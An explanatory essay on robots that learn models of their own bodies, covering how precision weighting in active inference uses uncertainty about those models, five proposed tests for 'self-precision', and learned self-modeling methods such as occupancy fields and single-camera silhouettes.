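# Robots and learning agents with uncertain models of their own bodies, and whether that uncertainty is self-precision

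## Self-models, uncertainty and precision

Some robots learn a model of their own body by moving and recording what happens. Roboticists call this a self-model, a term that covers any model a system holds that predicts the system's own body, states or behaviour. Self-models are rarely exact. An arm may be a centimetre longer than it is in the model, or a motor may slip, so a robot can be uncertain where its own hand is, and engineers can often quantify that uncertainty. Does such a robot have precision over a self-model, as the term is used in active inference, a theory of perception and action that comes mainly from neuroscience?

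"Self-precision" is a working phrase for that property. It combines the established ideas of a self-model (philosophers of mind also write of a phenomenal self-model, the self as it appears in experience) and precision, a statistical measure of reliability. Self-precision is a system's estimate of how reliable its predictions about itself are, which the system uses to weight what it infers and does. A robot's error bar on its hand position is therefore not self-precision if no part of its controller uses it.

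### Joints, body models and policies

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints. Some joints rotate, like an elbow, and others slide, like a drawer. An encoder in each joint measures its angle or extension, and these readings are a robot's main source of proprioception, a body's sensing of its own posture and movement. The hand's position also depends on the lengths of the links. With the elbow at 90 degrees, for example, a 32 cm forearm puts the hand 2 cm farther from the elbow than a 30 cm forearm does. To work out where its hand is, a robot can use a kinematic self-model, which maps joint positions or motor commands to the positions of its body parts.

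Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, built a self-model from camera images, joint readings and a few outside measurements of the hand. Their method moves one joint at a time. The hand's motion then depends only on that joint's axis and angle, so the axis can be calculated from the motion. Combining the joints in order from the base outward gives the hand's position. On a real six-joint arm, the median error over 15 postures was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated nominal model of the same arm.

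However, this model gives a single hand position for each set of joint readings, with no variance. A robot can have an accurate self-model without any estimate of how far to trust it. The model's internal measures of fit cannot replace that estimate. In simulation, Chen and Tan compared two models of a seven-joint arm that differed only in their joint axes. With either model, a solver found joint angles that put the predicted hand within about 0.03 mm of the target on average. When the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by 2.3 mm on average with one model and by 7.6 mm with the other.

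A forward model predicts the next state from the present state and a command. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) describes it as running in the same direction as the body, from motor command to movement. An inverse model runs in the opposite direction, from a desired movement to the command that would produce it. Forward models are easier to learn because the learner can soon check each prediction against what it senses, but it gets no such feedback on what the ideal command would have been.

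A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that uses rewards to learn a policy, a rule for which action to take in which state. In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) let simulated robots move at random, trained a forward model of the body (the self-model) on the recordings, and then had the agent practise inside it. The agent picks an action from a starting state, the self-model predicts the next state, and the agent picks its next action from that prediction, until the episode ends. With only 1,000 recorded states, the advantage of practising this way over learning directly from the same amount of data grew with the body's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move (R² of 0.90, though over just six bodies). Because each prediction is the input to the next, errors carry forward, and the basic set-up doesn't mark which predictions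 are poor.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about a body

Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or from the wrong model, and more data can reduce it. A robot's uncertainty about the length of its own forearm is epistemic, and a few well-chosen movements will reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the process. If a motor jitters, the same command leaves the hand in slightly different places, and a thousand more trials improve the estimate of that scatter without reducing it.

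Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two with the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within each candidate model (aleatoric) + variance between the candidates' mean predictions (epistemic)

For example, a gripper might be on the end of a rod that is equally likely to be 30 or 32 cm long, with a motor whose jitter has a variance of 0.25 cm². The two mean predictions are each 1 cm from their average of 31 cm, so the epistemic variance is 1 cm² and the total is 1.25 cm². Once a few touches against a wall at a known distance have settled the length, only the 0.25 cm² from jitter remains.

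The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a die roll counts as random in a model that leaves out the details of the throw, but as predictable in one that tracks them. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin. Similarly, part of a motor's jitter may come from slack in the gears, whose effect depends on which direction the motor last turned, and a self-model that records the direction could predict that part. A robot's estimate of the irreducible noise in its body therefore depends partly on what its self-model leaves out.

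Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lot of epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critical review of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, considers a case where only two candidate models are left, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between candidates, but almost gone if it means the number of candidates left. The rod of 30 or 32 cm is close to this case. Researchers who study learning agents often measure disagreement, typically within an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is itself contradictory. I think the split is still useful for a robot in the engineer's sense, where epistemic uncertainty is a reason to test the body and aleatoric uncertainty is a reason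 to leave a wider margin.

Both terms can be small while the prediction is badly wrong. If the rod has bent, no straight rod of any length fits it, and the formula covers only the candidates in the model. Haußmann and colleagues class this error as epistemic too, but more data will not remove it unless the model is changed. They also warn that whether an uncertainty estimate rises when conditions change depends on the method.

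### Precision as a weight

Precision is the inverse of variance. Suppose a robot's body model puts its hand at 10 cm along a table edge, with variance 4, and a camera reading puts it at 14 cm, with variance 1. The precisions are 0.25 and 1. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the best combined estimate is the average of the two positions, each weighted by its precision:

(0.25 × 10 + 1 × 14) ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 13.2 cm

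The precisions add up to 1.25, so the variance of the estimate is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, smaller than that of either source. Now change only the variance that the robot assigns to the camera, from 1 to 16. The camera's precision drops to 0.0625, and the same two positions give

(0.25 × 10 + 0.0625 × 14) ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625) = 10.8 cm

with variance 3.2. The hand has not moved and neither reading has changed, yet the estimate has shifted by 2.4 cm, and a controller that steers by it will send the arm somewhere else. Precision is in this respect more than a report on the estimate, because it helps to determine what the estimate is.

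The same calculation can start from the body model's 10 cm and correct it by a fraction of the 4 cm mismatch. The fraction is 0.8 when the camera's variance is 1, and 0.2 when it is 16. Work on active inference usually treats precision as such a gain on prediction errors. Mišić and Horii (2026), in *Sensory Precision Inference for Multimodal Arbitration under Uncertainty*, define precision as the expected reliability of an observation.

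Expected reliability can be wrong, and the consequences depend heavily on whether it is too high or too low. In the hand example, the variance the robot would report compares with the actual variance of its errors as follows.

| Assumed camera variance | True camera variance | Estimate | Reported variance | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.2 cm | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.8 cm | 3.2 | 3.2 |
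| 16 | 1 | 10.8 cm | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 16 | 13.2 cm | 0.8 | 10.4 |

A robot that gives too little weight to a good camera wastes information, but giving too much weight to a bad one is much worse. In that case the robot calculates a variance of 0.8 when the real variance is 10.4. If it had ignored the camera and used only its body model, the variance would have been 4.

Real robots need this kind of fusion because their body models are inaccurate. In *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots* (2019), a humanoid reached with its right arm for four fixed locations, ten times. Its body model still differed from the real robot, even though the experimenters had verified the model and calibrated the camera. The arm did not reach all the locations using joint encoders alone, but it did when it also used vision, and by the shortest paths.

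In *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021) used precision to keep a simulated two-joint arm working after a sensor failed. Eight seconds into the run, the encoder reading for one joint froze. To find the faulty source, the controller compares prediction errors with their normal spread and keeps two extra estimates of the posture, one from the joint sensors and one from the camera. It then sets the faulty sensor's precision to zero. The arm recovered in 60 milliseconds and settled within 0.003 radians of its target. When the precisions stayed fixed, the first joint stopped 0.17 radians (nearly 10 degrees) short of its target, in a compromise between the frozen encoder's reading and the camera's. Precision therefore changes how the arm moves. But the designers wrote the rule that sets it to zero,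 and the arm does not estimate how reliable the encoder has become.

Making that estimate is a further problem, since signals do not arrive with their reliability attached. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, stress that a brain has to infer precision as well. The free-energy formula that Baioumy and colleagues use contains one way to do it. For a single reading, each sensor contributes

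½ × (precision × squared error − ln precision)

With the squared-error term alone, a system could reduce the sum to zero by setting all precisions to zero. The logarithm prevents this by increasing the sum as precision falls. Averaged over many readings, the sum is smallest when precision equals one divided by the mean squared error, so a camera that kept missing by about 4 cm would end up with a precision of 1/16, the value that moved the hand estimate to 10.8 cm. Mišić and Horii had a network infer precisions in a similar way while it interpreted images of handwritten digits, paired with artificially generated sound and touch signals for the same digits. When they added noise to one channel, its inferred precision fell. Because the network modeled only the digits, its precision estimates did not involve a self-model.

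Prediction errors are an imperfect guide to reliability because they can fall to zero while the estimate is wrong. Lanillos and Cheng (2018), in *Adaptive robot body learning and estimation through predictive coding*, describe a case where the predicted signal depends on the square of a joint angle. A joint angle and its negative then give the same predicted signal, so the robot's estimate can settle on a posture with one joint bent the wrong way.

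### Active inference and predictions about oneself

In active inference, an agent has a generative model, a model of how hidden causes produce its sensations, and both perception and action reduce the mismatch between the model's predictions and those sensations. (Formally, the agent minimises variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising the sensations are under the model.) *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) describes how an agent can do this by revising its predictions, which is perception, or by acting to bring about the sensations it predicts. To lift an arm, on this account, the brain predicts the feel of a lifted arm, and reflexes move the muscles until the prediction comes true. Precision determines how much each mismatch counts. The precision of the evidence that the arm is still down has to fall briefly, or that evidence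 would cancel the prediction before the arm moved. When the agent plans, it compares policies (candidate courses of action) by how well their likely outcomes match its preferences and how much it would learn from them.

Limanowski and Friston (2020) studied a human counterpart of the hand example in *Active inference under visuo-proprioceptive conflict*. Participants saw a hand posture that disagreed with the one they felt, and were asked to match a moving target with either the seen or the felt hand. In a simulated agent, raising the expected precision of vision improved matching with the seen hand, and raising that of proprioception improved matching with the felt hand. The same model captured how the participants behaved.

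Active inference accounts of the self require more than a weight on a sensor. In *‘Seeing the Dark’* (2018), Limanowski and Friston argue that the system must also predict precision, with higher levels of the model sending expected precisions down to lower ones. They exclude purely local adjustments, such as the way a sensory circuit adapts to contrast. Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, comes closest to self-precision as defined above. In Deane's account, the self-model includes an estimate of the precision of the system's own action model, meaning how reliably its actions produce the outcomes it expects. This estimate can be too high or too low. Deane builds a theory of consciousness on it, but a robot could have such an estimate whether or not that theory is right. A variance on the position of a robot's hand describes only uncertainty about where the body is, not whether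 the robot's next action will work.

The word "precision" also means different things in different papers. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) simulate a forager that infers its hunger, thirst and oxygen from noisy internal signals. This is an artificial form of interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition. Their precision parameter is the probability that a signal matches the true level, and they note that it is not an inverse variance. It still determines how much weight a signal gets, but its values are not directly comparable with those in the hand example.

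Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, wrote that an agent's inference about its own states of mind may rest on representations of precision that conventional AI lacks. Language models produce probabilities, but these are for the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. A forward model predicts where the system's own body will be after a command, and the system's joint sensors can check that prediction a moment later.

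## Tests for whether a machine's uncertainty counts as self-precision

A robot arm that gives a frozen encoder zero weight uses precision, but it may have no estimate of its own reliability. The accounts that could settle whether such cases count as self-precision come from philosophy and neuroscience. Most are theories of human experience, so they rarely specify what an engineer should measure, and they differ on what matters in a self-model. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's account is the oldest, and several of the others build on it.

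### Metzinger's self-model theory

Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, argues that selves do not exist, but the experience of being someone does. It arises because the brain runs a model of the whole organism. This self-model can help control movement even when it is unconscious. Metzinger reserves the term "phenomenal self-model" for the conscious part, which the brain currently embeds in its global world-model, a single integrated picture with the person at its centre. The human mirror system, which responds when we watch other people act, belongs to the unconscious part. Metzinger also credits a four-legged robot with an unconscious self-model.

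The rubber-hand illusion shows how quickly the content of a self-model can change. An experimenter hides a person's hand and strokes it in time with a rubber hand that the person can see. The person starts to feel the strokes in the rubber hand and, when pointing to the hidden hand, misjudges it as closer to the rubber one than it is. In one experiment that Metzinger cites, experimenters bent a rubber finger backwards. Only 2 of 120 people reported pain, but many pulled their real hand away. Deane explains the illusion in terms of precision, arguing that the matching strokes make vision seem reliable and that the brain gives less weight to the conflicting signals from the real arm.

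In Metzinger's theory the phenomenal self-model is also transparent, which means that the person does not recognise it as a model, much as we look through a window without noticing the glass. Limanowski and Friston explain that Metzinger counts a representation as transparent when introspective attention cannot reach the process that constructs it, and as opaque when attention can reach it, as in deliberate thought or a lucid dream. Transparency makes an experience feel real whether or not it is accurate, so a hallucination can be transparent. Someone who accepts the theory still experiences a body rather than a model of one.

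Transparency is hard to turn into a test for machines. Metzinger applies the term to conscious representations, so an unconscious self-model is neither transparent nor opaque. Transparency is also in tension with self-precision, because a system that estimates the reliability of its body model treats the model as something that may be wrong, which is closer to opacity.

### Predicting precision

Limanowski and Friston propose a computational account of opacity, in which a representation can become opaque if the system can predict the precision of the evidence behind it. They describe sending such predictions down to lower levels as a mental action, which they identify with attention.

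*Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated agent along these lines. The agent has to keep its attention on an object, but its mind sometimes wanders. At the lowest level it infers what it is perceiving. One level up, it infers its own attentional state and can select a policy that changes it. A third level represents meta-awareness, the capacity to notice what one is attending to. This level sets how precisely the agent's observations indicate its attentional state. When that precision is low, the agent has little evidence that its mind has wandered, and so little reason to bring its attention back.

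*From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) describes a simpler agent with two levels. The upper level is either "focused" or "distracted", and the agent's only actions are to stay in its current state or switch. This attentional state sets the precision of the lower level, so a distracted agent updates its beliefs more slowly.

In models like these, precision is often an inverse temperature, as in *Bistable perception, precision and neuromodulation* (2022). It acts as an exponent on probabilities. Suppose a sensor in a robot's gripper favours the right answer, open or closed, by odds of 3 to 1. The robot starts from even odds and gets three independent readings of "closed". At a precision of 1, the odds rise to 27 to 1, which is what the sensor justifies. At 0.5 they reach only about 5 to 1, and at 2 they reach 729 to 1. A robot that attends too closely to its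 gripper can therefore become far too sure that it is open or closed.

Sandved-Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that estimates something about itself and acts on the estimate, but they supplied the list of attentional states. The simulation shows that such a hierarchy can work, but not whether brains have one or whether a robot could learn one.

### Can a system predict the precision of its own policies?

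Precision need not concern the senses. *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, an account of how people lose themselves in a demanding activity they have practised, points out that precision can also attach to beliefs about how the world changes, to preferences and to the choice of policy. Policy precision is especially relevant to self-precision because it expresses an agent's confidence in its own choice of action. *Bistable perception* gives a standard formula:

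probability of a policy ∝ exp(−γ × expected free energy)

Here γ is the policy precision. The agent compares policies by their expected free energy, and lower is better. Suppose reaching for a cup has an expected free energy of 1 with the left arm and 2 with the right. When γ is 0.25, the agent picks the left arm 56% of the time, which is close to chance. It picks the left arm 73% of the time when γ is 1 and 98% of the time when γ is 4.

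Limanowski and Friston argue that no agent can predict this kind of precision. Their argument has six steps:

1. To decide what to do, an agent compares policies by what it expects each one to bring about.
2. Those expectations include how precise the evidence will be. An agent that commits to an eye movement also commits to discounting the visual motion that the movement causes, and cannot reverse this until it selects another action.
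3. Predictions of precision therefore come from policies.
4. To predict the precision of a policy, the agent would need another policy, this time about policies.
5. Predicting the precision of that policy would take yet another one, and so on without end.
6. So an agent cannot predict the precision of its own policies, and its beliefs about what it is doing are always transparent.

They suggest that dopamine helps to optimise the precision of policies. They claim only that the agent cannot predict this precision.

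Step 4 looks doubtful, because a prediction of precision can come from a belief about a state. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022) describes an agent whose upper-level affective state sets the precision of its action model at the start of each trial, replacing a fixed value. The agent thus estimates in advance how reliable its action model will be, without needing a further policy.

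Limanowski and Friston could reply that sending a precision downwards is a mental action by their definition, so the affective state functions as a policy. But then step 5 fails, because the agent need not predict the precision of the upper level too, and the chain can stop there. Modellers routinely stop it by assumption. For example, *Bistable perception* treats the priors over its precision parameters as infinitely precise, so the model never revises them.

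In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) analyse nested systems in which each inner system has beliefs about the beliefs of the one around it. Each extra level adds complexity and must improve predictions enough to justify it, so the number of levels stays finite. They conjecture that there is always an innermost "cognitive core" that has beliefs but that nothing in the system has beliefs about.

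If they are right, every system leaves some part of itself unestimated, because no system predicts the precision of its own top level. That part need not be its confidence in moving an arm. Designers usually set a robot's top level by hand, but that alone would not disqualify the robot from having self-precision.

### Confidence in one's own actions

In Deane's account, the agent infers the precision of its own action model, so the account can be right only if the regress argument is wrong or at least overstated. Deane calls this inference subjective valuation, and it covers several timescales at once. For example, someone tipping a watering can expects water now and a taller plant in a few weeks, and may be more confident of one than of the other.

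Subjective valuation also affects what the agent does next. Deane argues that if an agent's prediction errors fall more slowly than it expected, it feels bad and becomes less confident in its current policy. It may then switch to something more promising, as a musician might put aside a piece that isn't getting easier.

This valuation ultimately depends on which outcomes keep the organism alive. An animal's model predicts a normal body temperature with such high precision that evidence of overheating cannot revise the prediction, so the animal has to make it true by finding shade. Deane also uses the account to compare species. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches at random when it is hungry, whereas rodents, ants and bees head for places where they have found food before. Deane takes this random search as a sign that the worm has no model of its control over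 future outcomes and so is unlikely to be conscious.

Some drug experiences seem to count against Deane's account. People who have taken 5-MeO-DMT, a strong psychedelic, sometimes report vivid experience with no sense of self. Deane's explanation is that the drug floods the brain with prediction errors. The results of the person's actions become unpredictable, and the brain stops inferring that it controls what it senses. In this account, the process that evaluates control keeps running but returns a very low value.

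The evidence here consists of reports written afterwards, so it cannot show what the brain was computing. Still, the distinction between low and absent self-precision is useful for machines. A robot that assigns a huge variance to the result of its next movement has low self-precision, while Chen and Tan's self-model does not estimate variance and so has no self-precision.

In *A beautiful loop*, Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) propose a "hyper-model" that controls precision globally, with states that set the weighting rules for every layer of inference in the system. They argue that because the layers also repeatedly share their beliefs with one another, the world-model comes to contain the knowledge that it exists, a property they call epistemic depth.

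They also distinguish epistemic depth from self-consciousness, because the knowledge is spread through the whole world-model and does not belong to a represented self. A hyper-model therefore need not be about the system's body or actions, and a robot could estimate the reliability of its own arm very well without a hyper-model. *Awareness of being* (2026), which models mindfulness and mind-wandering, suggests that attention to a single parameter that controls the system's mode of processing could be one ingredient of epistemic depth, but calls the connection speculative.

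### Five tests

The list below combines what these authors' accounts require, stated as things someone could observe in a machine. None of the authors proposes the list itself.

| Test | An observation that would pass | An observation that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content: is the uncertainty about the system itself? | The robot has a variance for where its own command will leave its hand | The robot has a variance only for what a picture shows |
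| Calibration: does it track real error? | The variance rises on the movements where the arm misses by more | The variance stays the same after a joint works loose |
| Control: does it change what the system does? | Altering the variance alone changes the movement | Engineers read the variance on a screen and the controller ignores it |
| Anticipation: does the system predict it? | The weight on the camera falls before the hand goes behind a box | The weight falls only after errors have built up |
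| Stake: does the system's survival depend on it? | Overconfidence in its own movements can leave the robot without power | The arm misses, tries again and loses nothing |

The content, calibration and control tests cover the working definition of self-precision. The anticipation test adds Limanowski and Friston's requirement, and the stake test adds Deane's. A machine can pass one of these last two tests and fail the other.

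To pass the **content** test, the uncertainty must be about the system itself. Both Metzinger's and Deane's accounts require this test, because Metzinger's self-model takes its content from the system's own properties and Deane's valuation concerns the system's own actions. The test is hard to apply when a model covers the body and its surroundings together. If a robot is unsure where a box will end up after a push, the cause may be the arm or the box. An experimenter can separate the two by loosening a joint while keeping the same box, and then changing the box while keeping the same arm. Uncertainty that changes with the arm is about the robot.

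An agent can model its body's movement without modeling itself as the cause. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa discuss an example from earlier work, a fish that models itself as carried through the water by a world that delivers food to its mouth. They argue that a sense of agency requires beliefs about one's own internal states and how one's actions depend on them. A robot that is uncertain only about its arm's position passes the content test for its body, but to pass it for its actions, the robot must also be uncertain about what its commands will do.

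**Calibration.** Precision is defined as expected reliability, so a robot's reported uncertainty should rise and fall with its errors. No account requires perfect accuracy, and Deane's explicitly allows for over- and underconfidence. Suppose an arm misses by 1 cm on half of its movements and by 2.65 cm on the other half. A robot that always reports an uncertainty of 2 cm matches the overall root-mean-square error, but it fails the test because its reports don't distinguish the more accurate movements from the less accurate ones.

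Healthy brains would sometimes fail a strict version of this test, because they briefly discount evidence that the body is still when a movement starts. Metzinger's *The Problem of Mental Action* (2017) describes the start of an action as a useful form of self-deception. A fair test therefore compares precision with error over whole movements and allows a brief dip in precision at the start.

**Control.** A system passes this test if its uncertainty estimate affects its behaviour. Every active inference account here requires the test, because each treats precision as a weight. The cleanest check is to change the uncertainty estimate but not the predictions, and see whether the behaviour changes. Systems can pass in different ways. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa distinguish passive metacognition, in which beliefs about one's beliefs can affect those beliefs only through the system's boundary with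 the world, from active metacognition, which adjusts them directly. Their example of the passive kind is a person who suddenly cannot taste coffee, reflects on it and acts accordingly. A robot that slows down when it is unsure of its arm resembles this person. A robot that changes the weights on its own sensors is closer to the active kind, which is also what Limanowski and Friston mean by mental action.

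**Anticipation.** Limanowski and Friston are the clearest in requiring that a system predict its precision. The agent built by Sandved-Smith and colleagues does this, and the hyper-model that Laukkonen and colleagues propose would do it for every layer. The regress argument shows at most that the top level goes unpredicted, so predicting precision at one level is enough to pass.

The network in *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering* (2025) has a parameter that balances its own predictions against its sensory input. When average error over a recent window falls close to a lower threshold, the parameter tends to switch to a high value, and the network relies on its predictions. When the error nears an upper threshold, the parameter tends to switch back. The parameter therefore adapts to past errors but does not anticipate new ones.

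*Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020) describes a borderline case. The agent sets the precision of its prediction about the current state before each new observation. The less its belief about its policy has moved from the prior, the higher the precision, so the precision depends on the agent's own uncertainty about its policy. But the designers chose the formula, and the agent cannot detect when this uncertainty stops correlating with its errors.

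A hand-written rule such as "reduce the camera's weight near the box" would pass a test that checks only timing. An experimenter can detect such a rule by replacing the box with a glass one, so that the camera can still see the hand inside. A robot that predicts precision from a model of its situation should learn to keep the camera's weight up, while a robot with the fixed rule will keep lowering it.

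**Stake.** Only Deane's account requires that the system have something to lose. The simulated agent in the mind-wandering study can at worst lose its place in the task, and Limanowski and Friston's argument about mental action does not depend on survival. A robot could pass if its misjudgements about itself affected something it has to keep within bounds, such as battery charge or motor temperature, and it took that into account when choosing actions. There is a separate dispute about whether a battery can stand in for a living body.

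### Self-precision and experience

The five tests determine what a system estimates and how it uses the estimate, not whether it is conscious. An engineer can run them by changing a variance and watching the arm. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, state that active inference is not in itself a theory of consciousness. Its mathematics also describes simple reflexes, so we can infer very little about whether a system has experiences from the fact that it weights signals by precision.

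Critics can also object that talk of precision only redescribes mental states. Calling attention "predicted precision" or a bad mood "low confidence in one's policies" may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why either should feel like anything. Deane raises this objection and replies that experience is subjective because a system interprets each signal by what it means for the precision of its own action model. On this account, everything the system perceives has a meaning for it, which gives "for me" a definite sense. But critics can still ask why this should feel like anything, because a robot could presumably interpret its signals in this way without feeling. Deane has identified experience with a particular computation but has not shown why that computation must be felt.

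Whyte and colleagues take a more modest approach, collecting models of well-studied effects and looking for what the models have in common. One such effect is binocular rivalry, in which each eye gets a different picture and the person sees first one and then the other. In the active inference model, attending to one picture makes the evidence for it precise, while uncertainty about the other grows until it is worth switching. The model explains why switching slows when people attend to something else, and why rewards change how long each picture is seen. Models that treat the switching as passive have trouble explaining either finding.

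A mere redescription would not do that, so the objection is wrong about the models' scientific content. It still applies to experience. Whyte and colleagues have to assume that the content of awareness corresponds to the model's beliefs in order to infer what a person sees, and anyone inferring experience from a robot's self-precision would have to make the same assumption.

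## Learning a model of the body and finding out which body it is

The five tests can be applied to a robot only if it has a model of its body. Engineers usually write that model, as they did for Shakey, a robot that scientists in California built around the time of the Moon landings (Rao 2022, *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body*). But a hand-written model becomes inaccurate when a part bends or wears. A robot that learned its model from its own movements can move again and refit it.

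### From random movement to a plan

Learning usually follows four steps:

1. The robot moves at random, which roboticists call motor babbling.
2. At each posture it records its joint readings together with evidence of where its body is, usually camera images.
3. A program fits a model that predicts the body's appearance or position from the joint readings.
4. A planner searches the model for joint angles that would achieve a goal, and the robot moves to them.

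Random movement wastes time on postures that teach the model little. However, it requires no prior knowledge of the body, and because the recordings don't come from any one task, the same model can be used for many tasks. Babbling can also train a model in the reverse direction, to estimate joint angles from images. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020), a survey, describes such a network for the humanoid iCub, trained on recordings of the robot's own head and arm movements.

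In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson of Columbia University followed these steps with a four-jointed arm. According to the university's account, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the arm recorded about 1,000 random trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, a neural network's predictions matched the real arm to within about 4 cm. In 2006, Lipson's robots could simulate themselves only as stick figures, according to Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*.

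The arm then had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It always succeeded when it could recalibrate its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it had to carry out the whole plan without feedback. A 4 cm error is harmless if the robot can correct it at the next step, but otherwise it can ruin a grasp. A robot that could estimate its own model's error could use that estimate to decide when to stop and check. In this study, the researchers rather than the robot measured the error, by comparing the model with the arm.

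They also swapped one part of the arm for a 3D-printed piece that extended the gripper and changed its angle. The robot detected the change, retrained its model and resumed its task with little loss of performance.

### What form the model should take

An explicit simulation describes the body as links and joint axes, as Chen and Tan's model does. Engineers can read its parameters, and the geometry still holds at postures the robot never recorded. Chen and Tan tested each joint of their simulated arm between 4 and 61 degrees beyond the range they used for fitting. But they had to tell the program which parts connect to each other, and an explicit model will fit badly if damage changes the body in a way that the model's structure cannot represent.

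A general neural network doesn't need that structure, but someone must decide in advance what it should predict, such as the position of the hand. That is a serious limitation in a crowded workspace, where the elbow may hit something even when the hand is in the right place. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a network that models the whole body by predicting whether any given point in space lies inside it. Roboticists call this kind of model an occupancy field.

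Hu, Yu and Tan (2025) point out in *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* that an occupancy field doesn't distinguish the forearm from the hand. They instead represent the robot as thousands of small coloured ellipsoids, which the program groups into "bones". A network moves the bones according to the joint angles. This gives each link's position and surface appearance, and it needs only ordinary photographs. But the researchers had to train the model in stages, starting with the robot at rest, then letting the joints move over a small range and gradually widening it, for 600,000 steps in all.

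| Form of model | Question it answers directly | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simulation | Where is each joint axis? | Readable, and valid beyond the recorded postures | Someone must supply the body's structure |
| Network for one quantity | Where is the hand? | Needs no knowledge of the structure | Leaves out the rest of the body |
| Occupancy field | Is this point inside the body? | Covers the whole body, so it can predict collisions | Does not identify separate parts |
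| Ellipsoids grouped into bones | Where is this link, and what does it look like? | Gives shape, links and colour from photographs | Long training in stages |

### Asking whether a point is part of the body

Boyuan Chen, first author of the 2021 paper, similarly says in NSF's *Engineers build a self-aware, self-training robot that can avoid obstacles* that we know from our self-model what volume we occupy and how that volume changes as we move.

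The network takes a point's three coordinates and the robot's joint angles. In this version, it returns the point's distance from the body's surface, which is zero on the surface and negative inside the body. The same point above a table might be 3 cm outside the forearm with the elbow at 90 degrees and 1 cm inside it with the elbow at 60. To draw the whole body in one posture, a program queries the network at points throughout the workspace, which takes about 2.4 seconds.

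Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues placed four depth cameras around a four-jointed arm and one above it. The arm moved at random through 7,888 postures, taking about eight seconds for each. The cameras recorded points on its surface, and a network learned to return zero at those points. The network's predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace.

A planner can use such a model to reach for something because the output changes smoothly with the joint angles. Suppose a robot has an occupancy field for its hand alone and wants the hand at 24 cm along a table edge. At the current joint angles, the field gives values of 1, 3 and 0 at the points 20, 22 and 24 cm along. The average position, weighted by these values, is

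(1 × 20 + 3 × 22 + 0 × 24) ÷ 4 = 21.5 cm

so the hand is 2.5 cm short. Now the program turns the elbow by one degree inside the model, and the values become 0.5, 3 and 0.5:

(0.5 × 20 + 3 × 22 + 0.5 × 24) ÷ 4 = 22 cm

In the model, turning the elbow one degree brings the hand 0.5 cm closer to the target, so the program turns it further in that direction and calculates again. This slope, 0.5 cm per degree, is the gradient. Because the network is differentiable, the program can calculate the slope for every joint at once instead of trying each joint in turn. The real arm stays still until the search has finished.

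To touch a ball with any part of the arm, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled points on the ball and searched for joint angles that brought the network's output at those points to zero. The search started from thousands of postures at once and took about three seconds. To touch the ball with the hand, they needed to know where the hand was, so they added two layers to the part of the network that processes joint angles. Because it had already learned the shape of the whole body, the extended network located the hand to within about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained from scratch.

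They also tested the model in simulation with an obstacle. The planner proposed a path only if the model predicted no collision along it. In 100 tasks it found 95 such paths, of which 92 avoided the obstacle and three did not, though the model had predicted no collision for all 95.

The field can also help diagnose damage. The researchers unplugged one motor of the real arm, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees, and the gap between the predicted and observed body grew. A program then searched for the joint angles that would make the model match what the cameras saw. Whatever the command, the best match put that joint near 90 degrees, which pointed to a broken motor. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the hand, the inferred angles agreed with the commands, so the program diagnosed a change in the body's shape. These were the only two diagnoses it could give. With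 50 new postures and about eight minutes of further training, the model matched the altered arm.

### One ordinary camera

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023; journal version 2025) replaced five calibrated depth cameras with ordinary video from a single camera. They recorded 12,000 small images of a four-jointed arm, using joint angles nine degrees apart, and kept 2,000 for testing. A colour filter reduced each image to a silhouette.

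A silhouette contains no depth, so the network has to infer it. For each pixel, a program queries the network at 64 points along a line from the camera through the scene. At each point, the network returns a density, which indicates whether the body is there, and a visibility, which indicates whether the camera can see that point. The program multiplies the two, adds up the products along the line and compares the total with the pixel in the real silhouette. Training adjusts the network until the predicted and real silhouettes match.

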